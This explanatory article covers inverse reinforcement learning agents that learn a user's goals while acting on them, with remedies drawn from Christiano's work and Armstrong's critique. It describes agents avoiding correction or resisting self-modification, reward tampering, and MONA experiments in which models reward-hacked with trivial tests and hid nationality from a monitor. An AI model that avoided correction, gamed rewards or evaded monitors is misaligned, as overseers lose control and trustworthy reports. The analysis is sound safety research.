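# Inverse reinforcement learning agents that reason about their own future learning: two approaches and how each handles manipulation

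## Learning a person's goals while acting on them

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what a person wants from what the person does. In its usual form, a program first studies recorded behaviour and then acts on its conclusions. Some agents have to learn and act at the same time, so they act on a partial understanding of a person's goals and expect to learn more as they go. Such an agent needs a way to account for what it will learn later. If it judges its future actions by its current guess about the person's goals, it can gain by avoiding correction.

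A short article titled "IRL and VOI" describes this fault and two remedies. (VOI stands for value of information.) It was published on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles on mathematics and AI alignment, and appears to be by Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher. In the first remedy, the agent learns what the person wants it to do, including how it should respond to correction. In the second, the agent has a single fixed goal that is defined indirectly, and only its beliefs about what that goal is change. Christiano and Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, later disagreed about whether agents that learn people's goals would manipulate the people they learn from.

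### From behaviour to reward

A history is the record of what an agent has done and observed so far. A reward function assigns each outcome or history a number that measures how good it is. A policy is a rule for choosing the next action based on the current state of the world or, more generally, the whole history.

Most work on inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) models the problem as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The value of a policy is the expected total of these discounted rewards, R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ and so on. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from the reward function and looks for the policy with the highest value, while IRL starts from an expert's behaviour, usually recorded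 as sequences of states and actions, and looks for the reward function that best explains it.

Inverse reinforcement learning is attractive because people find reward functions hard to write down. *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2021) uses the example of a car merging into heavy traffic. A designer might give +1 whenever the car brings its speed closer to that of the car ahead, and −1 whenever the difference grows. This reward leaves out the gaps in front and behind, which the designer then has to add and balance by trial and error, whereas recordings of real drivers already reflect that balance.

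A person's behaviour does not determine a unique reward function, however. If every outcome is worth zero, every policy is optimal, so the all-zero reward function is consistent with any behaviour. Many reward functions that are more plausible also fit. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) calculates how much remains undetermined when the demonstrator favours better actions but chooses with some randomness. With n states and k actions, a reward function consists of n × k numbers. Knowing the demonstrator's policy perfectly gives only n × (k − 1) independent constraints on them, because the probabilities in each state must add up to one. In a world with 10 states and 4 actions, that is 30 constraints on 40 numbers, which leaves 10 free.

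The free numbers have a meaning: they are the values v(s) of the states, that is, how good it is to be in state s once everything that follows is counted. For any choice of v, exactly one reward function f produces the observed policy π:

f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′)

Here λ sets how random the demonstrator's behaviour is, T gives the probability of reaching state s′, and the sum runs over all next states. An observer cannot tell from behaviour whether a person enjoys what they are doing now or expects to enjoy what comes later. Someone who walks to the kitchen every morning may like the walk or the coffee. Cao and colleagues also prove that observing behaviour under the same reward function in two sufficiently different environments, or under two discount factors, can determine that function up to an added constant.

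Practical methods handle this ambiguity differently. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, characterised the set of reward functions that fit an expert's behaviour. Ng and Russell preferred those that make the expert's action clearly better than the next best one and keep the reward values small, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) explains. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) computed a probability for each candidate instead of choosing one.

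All of these methods also need a human model, an assumption about how a person's words and actions depend on what the person wants. Early IRL assumed that the expert acts optimally. A weaker assumption, also common in economics and cognitive science, is that the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × value). At β = 0 the person acts at random, and as β grows the person gets closer to always choosing the best action.

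### Demonstrations first, or learning and acting together

In many applications, the machine finishes learning a person's goals before it acts on them. In one, engineers recorded an expert helicopter pilot, inferred the pilot's preferences over 24 features of flight, and then trained a remotely controlled helicopter on the resulting reward function. Ambiguity about the true reward function does limited harm here. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) showed that its algorithm performs close to the expert's level, as measured by the expert's own reward function, even if it never recovers that function. Because learning ends before the machine acts, its actions cannot affect what it learns.

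Arbital's article gives a reason for abandoning this arrangement. Designers would like an AI system to ask when it is uncertain and to tell its user what it does and does not understand. To learn from the answers, the system has to mix learning with acting. Learning from correction requires the same mix, since a person who stops a robot halfway through a task gives it evidence about the task, and this can happen only while the robot is acting.

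Watching alone is also a poor way to learn some things. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses the example of teaching a robot to make coffee. The robot learns little by watching a person make a cup efficiently. It learns more if the person explains the steps and shows it where the spare coffee is, while the robot asks about the button with the steam symbol and tries making a cup itself, even if the result is undrinkable.

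An agent that acts while learning a person's goals influences what it learns. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022) studies a maze in which a human heads for a target and a learner controls the doors without knowing where the target is. At the start of each episode, the learner commits to a policy that determines the maze's layout, and the human then plans a route through it. The route depends on the layout, so the reward function the learner infers does too. In the experiments, the learner estimated the reward function much more accurately by choosing layouts carefully than standard IRL did from a fixed environment. Its influence was an advantage there because it used it to learn more about the human's goal.

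### Bayesian updating

An agent that keeps probabilities over reward functions updates them by Bayes' rule. Suppose a household robot starts out thinking its user is equally likely to prefer tea or coffee. Under the robot's model of human behavior, a user who prefers tea takes it nine times in ten, and a user who prefers coffee still takes tea three times in ten because the teapot is nearer.

The chance of seeing the user take tea is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6, and the chance of seeing them take coffee is 0.4. If the user takes tea, the probability of "prefers tea" becomes 0.45 / 0.6 = 0.75. If they take coffee, it becomes 0.05 / 0.4 = 0.125.

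Before the user moves, the robot can work out where its belief will be on average: 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.5. That is exactly where it started, and the agreement is no accident of the numbers. For a hypothesis θ and possible observations y, Bayes' rule gives p(θ|y) = p(θ) p(y|θ) / p(y). Multiply each possible future belief by the chance of reaching it, and p(y) cancels:

Σ p(θ|y) p(y) = p(θ) Σ p(y|θ) = p(θ)

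The last step holds because the probabilities of all possible observations under θ add up to one. Statisticians call a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value a martingale. Eliezer Yudkowsky named the law in the post *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, which uses witch trials as an example of breaking it. If the accused woman fled, the court took that as proof of guilt, and if she stayed, it concluded that the devil had held her back. Because the court expected to become surer of her guilt either way, it was not learning from what she did.

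The law does not require the possible changes to be equal in size. *The Principle of Redundant Reflection* (Metodiev, Marsman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an analyst who has seen five successes in a row and assigns probability 0.84 to the hypothesis that the success rate is unknown, rather than exactly one half. A sixth success, with a chance of about 0.80, would raise this probability to 0.90. A failure, with a chance of about 0.20, would lower it to 0.60. Weighted by their chances, the small rise and the large fall cancel out, so the analyst expects to learn something but expects no change in the probability on average.

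An agent that chooses its own experiments can therefore choose how much it will learn, but it cannot choose an experiment that it expects to favour one hypothesis, as long as the experiment doesn't change the fact in question. This limit doesn't apply to talking the user into liking tea, because that changes the user's preference.

### Why information is worth having

The value of information is how much better an agent expects to do if it learns something before it acts. For example, a driver has two roads to choose from. The short road crosses a bridge and takes 20 minutes if the bridge is open and 80 if it is closed. The long road always takes 40. The driver thinks there is a 0.7 probability that the bridge is open.

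Without further information, the short road takes 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 80 = 38 minutes on average, so the driver takes it. If the driver could find out by phone whether the bridge is open, they would take the short road when it is open and the long road when it is closed, for an average of 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 40 = 26 minutes. The call would save 12 minutes of driving on average, so the driver should make it if it takes less time than that. If the long road took 90 minutes, the driver would take the short road even with the bridge closed, so the call would save no time.

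The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers expected utility. The philosopher Brian Skyrms sets out the proof, which depends on the order of two operations, in *The Value of Knowledge*. Here, g(k, j) is what act j contributes to expected utility when the test gives result k.

- Deciding now: the maximum over acts j of Σ g(k, j), summed over the results k
- Deciding after the test: the sum over results k of the maximum over j of g(k, j)

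Choosing the best act separately for each result can never do worse than choosing one act for all of them.

Skyrms also states the assumptions explicitly. One is that the test must not spoil the thing tested, as happens in an Abbott and Costello film when Costello, who has to keep a match dry, lights it to make sure that it is. Another is that the decision maker must be certain that it will update correctly and then choose the best act. Skyrms imagines a compulsive loser who draws the right conclusion from every experiment but then takes the worst available option, and so has good reason to refuse free information. Judged by its current reward function, an agent is in a similar position if that function will have changed by the time it uses the information.

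### The cooperative game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model the human and robot together as players in a two-player game called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). The game starts with a random draw of the world's state and a parameter θ, which determines the human's reward function. Only the human sees θ, but both players know the distribution it was drawn from. At each step, both observe the state and act, see each other's action, and receive the same reward, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), where s is the state and aᴴ and aᴿ are the human's and robot's actions. The human's policy can depend on θ and the whole history, while the robot's can depend only on the history.

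Throughout the game, the robot's objective is for the human to do well by the human's own reward function, and the robot gets better at this as it learns what that function is. Sharing this payoff does not mean adopting the human's tastes, which would make the robot learn to want coffee for itself. Both players gain when the robot knows more, so neither needs a separate instruction to teach or to learn.

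Problems in which several players hold private information are generally extremely hard to solve. CIRL is easier because the only private information is θ, which the human sees once. A single coordinator who sees everything public could therefore hand each player a rule, with the human's rule giving an action for each possible θ. The coordinator faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which one decision maker cannot see the full state and keeps probabilities over it. The number of hidden states is the number of world states times the number of possible θ. Some optimal pair of policies therefore depends only on the current state and the robot's current belief about θ.

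POMDPs are still hard to solve. The result describes the best that two players could do if they agreed on their policies beforehand, and the paper includes the caveat that nobody can program a human to follow such an agreement.

In an example from the paper, a human wants paperclips and staples, valuing each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ. The human makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. At θ = 0.49, a human who thinks only of the present makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot infers that staples matter more and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, and the robot takes this as a sign of near indifference, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human gives up 0.02 to gain 4.1. In the best solution, the human makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.446 and 0.554. The common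 IRL assumption that people demonstrate by doing what is best for them therefore fails when they know a robot is learning from them.

Researchers now usually call these models assistance games. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues present them as an alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method of training AI assistants on people's judgements of their output, but note that earlier work had explored them only in simple settings. Planning under this kind of uncertainty is intractable in larger settings. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues give what they describe as the first provably efficient learning algorithms for a repeated version, in which the assistant sees only the human's actions.

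### Avoiding, steering and seeking a lesson

The maze with doors makes it easy to distinguish three things an agent might do to its learning signal, the behaviour or speech it learns from. Suppose the human is heading for either the east room or the west room, and the agent does not know which.

The learner can seek evidence about the person's goal by opening both doors and watching which route the person takes, since the two hypotheses then predict different routes. The value of information justifies doing this whenever the answer could change what the learner does next and is easy to get.

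The learner can also keep both doors shut, so that the human stands in the corridor whichever room is the goal. The learner's belief then does not change, because it has avoided the signal, much as a delivery robot might take a detour so that its user has no chance to redirect it.

The agent can instead steer the human by locking the west door because the east room is easier to serve, watching the human go east, and counting this as evidence that the human wanted the east room. A Bayesian learner with a sound human model gains nothing from this, because the human goes east under either hypothesis when the west door is locked, so the observation doesn't favour either one. Steering helps the agent only if the rule that infers a reward function from behaviour ignores the lock while the agent's planning accounts for it, or if the human comes to want whatever the lock has left available.

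Manipulation here means that the learner acts to change what it will learn because the change suits it, not because the change makes its learning more accurate. Influence alone doesn't count as manipulation, since the learner shapes the human's behaviour in all of these cases, including the harmless one.

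## Why the simple algorithm avoids correction

The most direct way to combine learning with acting is a two-step algorithm that the agent repeats after each new observation. The agent finds the reward function that best explains what the user has done so far, then takes the action that maximises that function. An agent that runs this algorithm and can predict its own behaviour has a reason to avoid people who might correct it. Arbital's article allows for refinements, such as a prior that favours plausible reward functions or a weighted average of several reward functions in place of the single best one, but none of them removes that reason.

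### The delivery robot

In the article's example, a robot has to deliver an item from a store but doesn't know whether the user wants it at home or at the office. Based on its observations so far, the robot assigns a credence of 60% to home and 40% to the office. The reward is 1 for delivering to the right place and 0 for delivering to the wrong one, and nothing else affects the reward. One of the routes home passes the restaurant where the user is having lunch. If the user wants the item at the office, they will see the robot going the wrong way and tell it so, and the robot will understand and turn around.

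The article describes the robot's behavior in words, but we can use its numbers to calculate how long a detour the robot would accept. Suppose the robot uses only the best-fitting reward function, which gives 1 to a home delivery and 0 to an office delivery. If it avoids the restaurant, it delivers to the home and expects a reward of 1. If it passes the restaurant, there is a 0.4 chance that the user will send it to the office, which its current reward function values at 0, so its expected reward is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. The robot will therefore accept a detour that reduces its reward by up to 0.4 to avoid the restaurant.

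This robot relies on the 40% when it predicts what the user will say, but treats home as certain when it scores the result. If it treated home as certain throughout, it would expect no correction and would have no preference between the routes.

Using the weighted average of both reward functions reduces the problem. Under the robot's current weights, a home delivery is worth 0.6 and an office delivery 0.4, so avoiding the restaurant is worth 0.6. Passing it leads to a home delivery with probability 0.6 and an office delivery with probability 0.4, for an expected value of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. The robot will still take a detour to avoid the restaurant if the detour lowers its reward by less than the difference, 0.08.

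The route past the restaurant is worth 1 to the user, because with the correction the item always arrives at the right place. Without the correction, the item arrives at the right place six times in ten, so the other route is worth 0.6. The feedback is therefore worth 0.4 to the user, but both versions of the robot would give up some reward to avoid it.

The same calculation works whenever the credence p in home is at least one half. The robot that uses the best-fitting reward function accepts a detour of up to 1 − p, and the robot that uses the weighted average accepts one of up to (2p − 1)(1 − p).

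| Credence in home | Longest detour, best-fitting reward function | Longest detour, weighted average | Value of the feedback to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.4 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.1 |

A robot that uses the best-fitting reward function will give up exactly as much reward to avoid the correction as the correction is worth to the user. If it uses the weighted average instead, it is indifferent to the correction at even odds. This is still a failure, because an indifferent robot won't give up anything to learn. The post *Value learners & wireheading* gives the example of a drone that has to bring someone a sandwich at home or at work. It assigns equal probability to each place and can find out where the person is by giving up a little reward. Under its current weights both destinations are worth the same, so it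 assigns no value to finding out, even though doing so would let it deliver the sandwich to the right place.

Good's theorem about free information doesn't protect the robot, which knows that after a correction it will choose by another standard.

### Cake or Death

In September 2016, Christiano referred to the article as his own in the comments on Armstrong's post *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* (2016). Armstrong replied that the article's problem was the same as the naive "Cake or Death" problem, which he had already described.

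*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) gives the full version. An agent has two candidate reward functions and thinks each is equally likely to be correct. One gives 1 for each cake it bakes, and the other gives 1 for each death it causes. The agent can bake one cake or cause three deaths. Before acting, it can ask its programmer which reward function is correct. There is no penalty for asking, and the answer would settle the question.

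There are three possible worlds: the agent asks and hears "cake", it asks and hears "death", or it doesn't ask. A sensible agent would score each action a like this:

Σ P(w|e, a) Σ u(w) P(C(u)|w)

The outer sum runs over worlds w and the inner sum over reward functions u. The evidence so far is e, and C(u) means that u is the correct reward function. The naive agent replaces P(C(u)|w), the probability that u is correct in world w, with P(C(u)|e, a), the probability that u is correct given only the evidence and the action a. In the naive version, both probabilities stay at 0.5 whatever the programmer answers.

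If the agent asks and hears "cake", it will bake one cake, which it now scores at 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. If it hears "death", it will cause three deaths, which it now scores at 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. It thinks the two answers are equally likely, so asking scores 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1. If it doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths, because they score 1.5 and one cake scores 0.5. The agent decides not to ask because 1.5 is higher than 1.

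Armstrong's earlier blog post, *Cake, or death!*, also gives the score with the correct formula. The cake counts in full if the programmer says "cake", and the three deaths count in full if the programmer says "death", so asking is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. Not asking is still worth 1.5, so the agent asks.

The naive agent scores its options the same way as the delivery robot that used the weighted average. That robot was indifferent at even odds because a delivery to either place would earn the same reward. Cake or Death also has even odds, but one option is three times as productive, which is enough to make the agent avoid asking. The incentive to avoid asking grows with the imbalance. If the agent could cause ten deaths, asking would score 2.75 and not asking would score 5, even though the answer would still be worth 0.5 by the correct formula.

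In Armstrong's general definition, an agent makes the error when, at time s, it uses its current values to assess what it will do at a later time t, when it will hold different values. Its later choices will follow the new values, so they look like mistakes by its current ones, and the agent acts to prevent the change. Armstrong adds that the error is obvious in so small a model but easy for designers to make without noticing, and the two formulas do look nearly alike. Scoring later choices by later values removes this error, but an agent that can foresee or influence the answer may still have reason to steer it.

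### Ignoring the feedback, or ignoring the change

The robot takes the detour because it foresees that the user will correct it and that it will obey. Arbital's article considers whether a less responsive or less foresighted robot would do better.

A robot that ignores feedback has no reason to avoid the user's remarks, because it goes to the house whatever the user says. But if the user switches the robot off whenever it is heading for the wrong place, it again has a reason to take the detour. With the best-fitting reward function, avoiding the user is worth 1 and meeting the user 0.6, the same as before. With the weighted average, avoiding the user is worth 0.6 and meeting the user 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so the robot would accept a detour that reduced its expected reward by up to 0.24. This is three times the reduction it would accept to avoid a spoken correction, because a corrected robot still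 delivers to the office, which has some value to it, while a robot that is switched off delivers nothing.

A robot that ignores the possibility that its values may change plans as if they never will. It doesn't avoid the restaurant, because it doesn't expect passing it to change anything. If its shortest route goes that way, it will meet the user and accept the correction, but it won't go even one street out of its way to learn. The article adds that such a robot can loop forever. For example, suppose the robot gives most weight to the latest remark it has heard. If a neighbour near the house tells it to try the office, and a receptionist at the office tells it to try the house, it will keep going back and forth, expecting each time to finish the trip.

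Research on people whose preferences change over time draws similar distinctions. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) defines three kinds of policy for such agents. A resolute agent sticks to the preferences it had at the start, like the robot that ignores feedback. A naive agent acts on its present preferences and overlooks that they will change. A sophisticated agent foresees the change and plans around it, as the robot does when it takes the detour. The three behave identically when an agent discounts later rewards exponentially, because its preferences stay consistent over time.

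*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) gives an example that closely resembles the delivery robot. Two people are choosing where to eat, and a doughnut shop tempts them more as they get closer to it. Alice, who is naive, plans to walk past the shop on her way to a vegetarian café, but stops at the shop instead. Beth, who is sophisticated, predicts that she would do the same on that route, so she takes a different one.

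Beth's detour seems prudent and the robot's seems perverse, although the reasoning is the same. A commenter on *Value learners & wireheading* explains that people call this kind of planning forward thinking when they approve of the earlier self's values, and self-sabotage when they side with the later self. Beth's later self has given in to temptation, while the robot's later self knows more about what the user wants. The simple algorithm doesn't represent this difference, so it treats a correction as a change of taste, even though the correction is new evidence about what the user wants.

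### Agents that can rewrite themselves

A robot that would go out of its way to avoid a correction would also have reason to make itself uncorrectable, if it could. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) studies agents that can do this. In the paper's model, each action combines something the agent does in the world with a choice of the policy or reward function it will have at the next step. The model assumes that the agent can make any such change at any time.

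They compare three ways an agent might score its options. All three add up expected future rewards, discounted by γ. They differ in which reward function scores a future step and in whether the agent expects to be following its present policy or a changed one at that step. The last column of the table matches them with the delivery robots.

| Kind of agent | Scores the future by | Expects later actions to come from | Attitude to changing itself | Delivery robot |
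|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The reward function it will have then | Either policy | In favour | None |
| Ignorant | Its present reward function | Its present policy | Indifferent | Ignores that its values will change |
| Realistic | Its present reward function | The policy it will have then | Against | Takes the detour |

The hedonistic agent fails worst. Everitt and colleagues imagine a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface and uses it to replace its reward function with one that always returns 1. By the hedonistic score this is the best possible move, because every future position will then count as perfect, whether or not the program is winning. An agent therefore can't escape the delivery robot's error simply by scoring the future with whatever reward function it has later, because how it came to have that function also matters.

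The ignorant agent scores all changes to itself equally, since it expects to keep acting as it does now. It doesn't resist modification, but it may damage itself by accident.

The realistic agent makes only harmless changes to its policy. Suppose its first policy is the best one by its first reward function, and a replacement would act worse by that function after some observation the agent thinks possible. Switching would then lower the expected total reward, so the agent doesn't switch. Every policy it does adopt therefore acts as well as the first one, at least in the situations it reaches.

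Everitt and colleagues present this as a safety result, and it is one for an agent that starts with the right goal. They measure performance by the first reward function and assume that it captures what the designers want. But a learning agent's first reward function is only a guess, and the same theorem implies that the agent will protect that guess. They acknowledge that a realistic agent will resist designers who try to correct a badly specified reward function, and that an agent whose reward function changes as it learns will want to turn itself into one that doesn't learn. The delivery robot that takes the detour would therefore choose to become the one that ignores feedback.

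*Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) reports related behaviour in trained language models, which are not IRL agents. However, *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) found that preferences measured in a range of recent models did not act as incentives.

The theorem also depends on perfect rationality. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) shows that the theorem fails for agents that sometimes choose badly, have slightly wrong values, misjudge their environment or discount the future at the wrong rate. The ability to self-modify can make such agents' performance deteriorate exponentially, and an agent that began with the right goals can gradually lose them. A realistic agent might therefore resist its users' corrections and still fail to preserve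 its own goal.

### When the user makes the change

In the 2016 model, only the agent can change its reward function, whereas in the delivery example the user changes it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) added a user. In its example, an agent on a small grid can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the agent's initial reward function mistakenly favours rocks. If the agent steps on the user's square, the user corrects the mistake. The agent can also step on two other squares that switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1.

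What the agent does depends on how it plans:

- A standard reinforcement learning agent, which maximises whatever reward it will receive, sets both rewards to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds alike.
- An agent that scores the future by its present reward function and foresees the correction walks around the user and collects rocks.
- An agent that scores the future by its present reward function and ignores the coming change doesn't avoid the user, and ends up collecting diamonds as intended.

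The agent that walks around the user is behaving like the delivery robot that takes a detour. Everitt and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, the only reason such an agent can have to influence its reward function is to preserve it. One assumption is that the reward function carries no information about the rest of the world. If it does, the agent might change it just to see how the user reacts.

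They don't conclude that ignoring the change is always better. An agent that foresees changes to its reward function will also protect it from accidents, so the choice depends on whether designers worry more about accidental damage or about being unable to make corrections. Designers may make this choice without realising it. Earlier analyses suggest that some variants of SARSA, which learns how good an action is given what the agent actually does next, may take the change into account, while Q-learning, which assumes that the agent will make the best choice at every later step, may ignore it.

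The agent that ignores the change succeeds on this grid partly because its direct route to the rocks crosses the user's square. If the user stood in a far corner, the agent would have no reason to go there and would collect rocks. Christiano wanted a robot that foresees the correction and goes to get it, which is the aim of both his remedies.

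## The first approach: learning what the user wants the robot to do

The user would say no if asked whether the delivery robot should avoid them so that they can't correct it. This answer is easy to predict, and the robot can learn it the same way it learns where the user wants the item. Christiano calls this remedy "preferences about process", and it is the first of the two he gives on Arbital.

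Strictly speaking, the robot is then no longer learning human values. The user cares about getting the item and doesn't care, for its own sake, how the robot decides where to take it. Christiano says the learned "values" work as robust instructions. Written instructions cover only the situations their author thought of, but a robot that can predict what the user would want it to do can work out an instruction for a new situation, such as a restaurant being on the way.

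The simple algorithm goes wrong when it uses its current guess about the user's goals to score what it will do after a correction. An agent with preferences about process predicts what the user would think of its next step. It leaves the user to weigh the consequences and doesn't score its later actions itself.

### Approval-directed and imitating agents

Christiano names two designs that work this way. He describes one in Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, where a human called Hugh oversees an agent called Arthur. For each available action, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give it if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh rates actions individually, giving higher ratings to those he expects to have better consequences.

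In practice, Hugh rarely has to rate anything. If Arthur could assign probabilities to statements in ordinary language, it could estimate how Hugh would rate each action from 0 to 1 if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide. This imaginary Hugh can spend more time on each decision than the real Hugh could, and can have powerful computers and many assistants. The real Hugh can then oversee many agents at once.

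A version that learns from examples needs some real ratings. Arthur assigns probabilities to what it will observe and to how Hugh will rate each action at each time. At every step, it takes the action with the highest expected rating for that step. Hugh can enter a rating for any action at any time, even long afterwards, and Arthur updates its predictions.

An imitating agent does not use ratings. Christiano describes it in one place as mimicking the user's behaviour. In Arbital's article on what he calls act-based agents, he describes it as taking the action the user would tell it to take. These descriptions lead to different behaviour in the delivery example. The user knows where they want the item, so they would never go to a restaurant to find out. A robot that copies what the user would do in its place therefore never asks, and goes to the user's home with probability 0.6 and to the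 office with probability 0.4. If the robot instead does what the user would tell it to do, given how little it knows, it goes to the restaurant first to ask.

### The delivery robot with ratings

Suppose we add invented ratings to the delivery example. In the original layout, one of the routes home passes the restaurant. The user would rate that route 1, because they can correct the robot at the restaurant. They would rate a detour around the restaurant at most 1 if they want the item at home and 0 if they want it at the office, so the robot expects a rating of at most 0.6 for the detour. It therefore takes the route past the restaurant.

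Now suppose the restaurant is out of the way, and going there carries a penalty of 0.1. The robot can also go straight to either address, where it won't meet the user. The last column of the table shows what happens if the user instead gives 1 to whichever action is really best and 0 to the others.

| Action | Rating if the user wants home | Rating if the user wants the office | Expected rating | Expected rating if only the best action scores |
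|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight home | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Straight to the office | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| To the restaurant first | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

With ratings that reflect how well each action turns out, the robot makes a detour to find the user. It would do so for any detour penalty below 0.4, which is exactly what the feedback is worth to the user. If the robot were 95% sure of home, going straight there would score 0.95, and it would skip the restaurant, as the user would also prefer. The robot needs no separate rule about the value of information, because the user takes that value into account when judging what the robot should do.

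The last column shows how easily this can fail. A user who knows the right address and approves only of the best action gives the restaurant 0 in both cases, so the robot goes straight home without asking. In an example from Christiano with the same structure, Arthur thinks that a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives across.

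Christiano suggests two corrections and thinks Hugh should probably use both. Hugh can withhold approval of crossing unless Arthur knows that the bridge is safe, or he can rate crossing an unsafe bridge very badly and penalize excessive caution only slightly. Either way, Hugh has to understand what Arthur doesn't know. The approach therefore relies on the user to do the calculation that the simple algorithm got wrong, and the user can get it wrong too.

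The user's judgement also limits how far the agent will go to learn. In Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano discusses Yudkowsky's example of an agent that considers taking the user's brain apart to update its model on all the information inside. The information might be valuable, but the user would not approve. Similarly, an agent firmly instructed to turn itself off does so if the user would rate shutting down highest, even if it believes it could serve the user better by staying on.

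### Why later ratings give no reason to manipulate

An approval-directed agent might try to make its user easier to please. Suppose a robot can spend the next hour working, which the user would rate 0.7, or flattering the user, which the user would rate 0.2. The flattery would raise each of the next ten ratings from 0.7 to 1.

An agent that adds up all its ratings expects 0.2 + 10 = 10.2 from flattery and 0.7 + 7 = 7.7 from work, so it flatters the user. An agent that maximises approval of its present action compares only 0.2 with 0.7, so it chooses work. The ten later ratings don't enter its calculation, so it has no reason to influence or avoid them, which is why it doesn't dodge correction.

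Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, prove a version of this for agents that learn by reinforcement. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, a training method that the group developed at Google DeepMind. The agent receives an immediate reward rᴵ for each action and an approval reward rᴬ, which is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. In state s, the agent learns to choose the action a that maximises

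rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

Unlike an ordinary reinforcement learning agent, a MONA agent does not count the expected total of all later rewards, so any foresight in its behaviour has to come from the overseer.

The proof uses a diagram with arrows showing which quantities influence which. An agent has an incentive to control a quantity if a path of arrows runs from its action, through that quantity, to something it is trying to maximise. For an ordinary agent, such paths run through every later state and reward, while for a MONA agent they run only through the state that its present action affects and the two rewards for that action. The theorem therefore shows that a MONA agent has an incentive to influence the present rating but not later ones.

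### The MONA experiments

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three environments where an early action can corrupt a later reward. They were looking for multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through an undesired strategy that takes at least two steps. In the main comparison, MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning received the same rewards and differed only in that ordinary reinforcement learning also credited early actions with later rewards.

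In the first environment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. Another model rated the tests for validity and correctness but ignored whether they covered the whole problem. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent wrote code that sorted the list. It earned less training reward but did better on independent tests. The researchers had prompted the model to program badly so that training had something to improve, which makes the setting somewhat artificial.

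In the second environment, the model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. In the invented applications, nationality predicted the right decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised summaries that mentioned nationality. The ordinary agent scored higher than it could have without using nationality, yet almost never set off the monitor. It had learned to describe the same finances more negatively for English applicants, for whom the right decision was rejection, than for Welsh ones. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply. The MONA agent scored about as well as it could without using nationality, and its score changed little when the nationality was changed.

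In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so that it encouraged mentions of nationality. The ordinary agent still hid the information in the tone of its summaries. The researchers think this happened because the model already tended not to mention nationality before training. The monitor's rating apparently had little effect, so the loan experiment is better evidence for short-sighted optimisation than for approval.

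The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid where an agent earns a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into a hole. The designers want it to push in only one box, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. An agent that first blocks the camera with a box can score twice. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) took the final rates for ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA from data the DeepMind group had released, and did not repeat the full training runs. He then replaced MONA's ideal approval with approval from simple classifiers trained to recognise intended and hacked behaviour.

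| Training | Hacks the reward | Behaves as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, Heath's best run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

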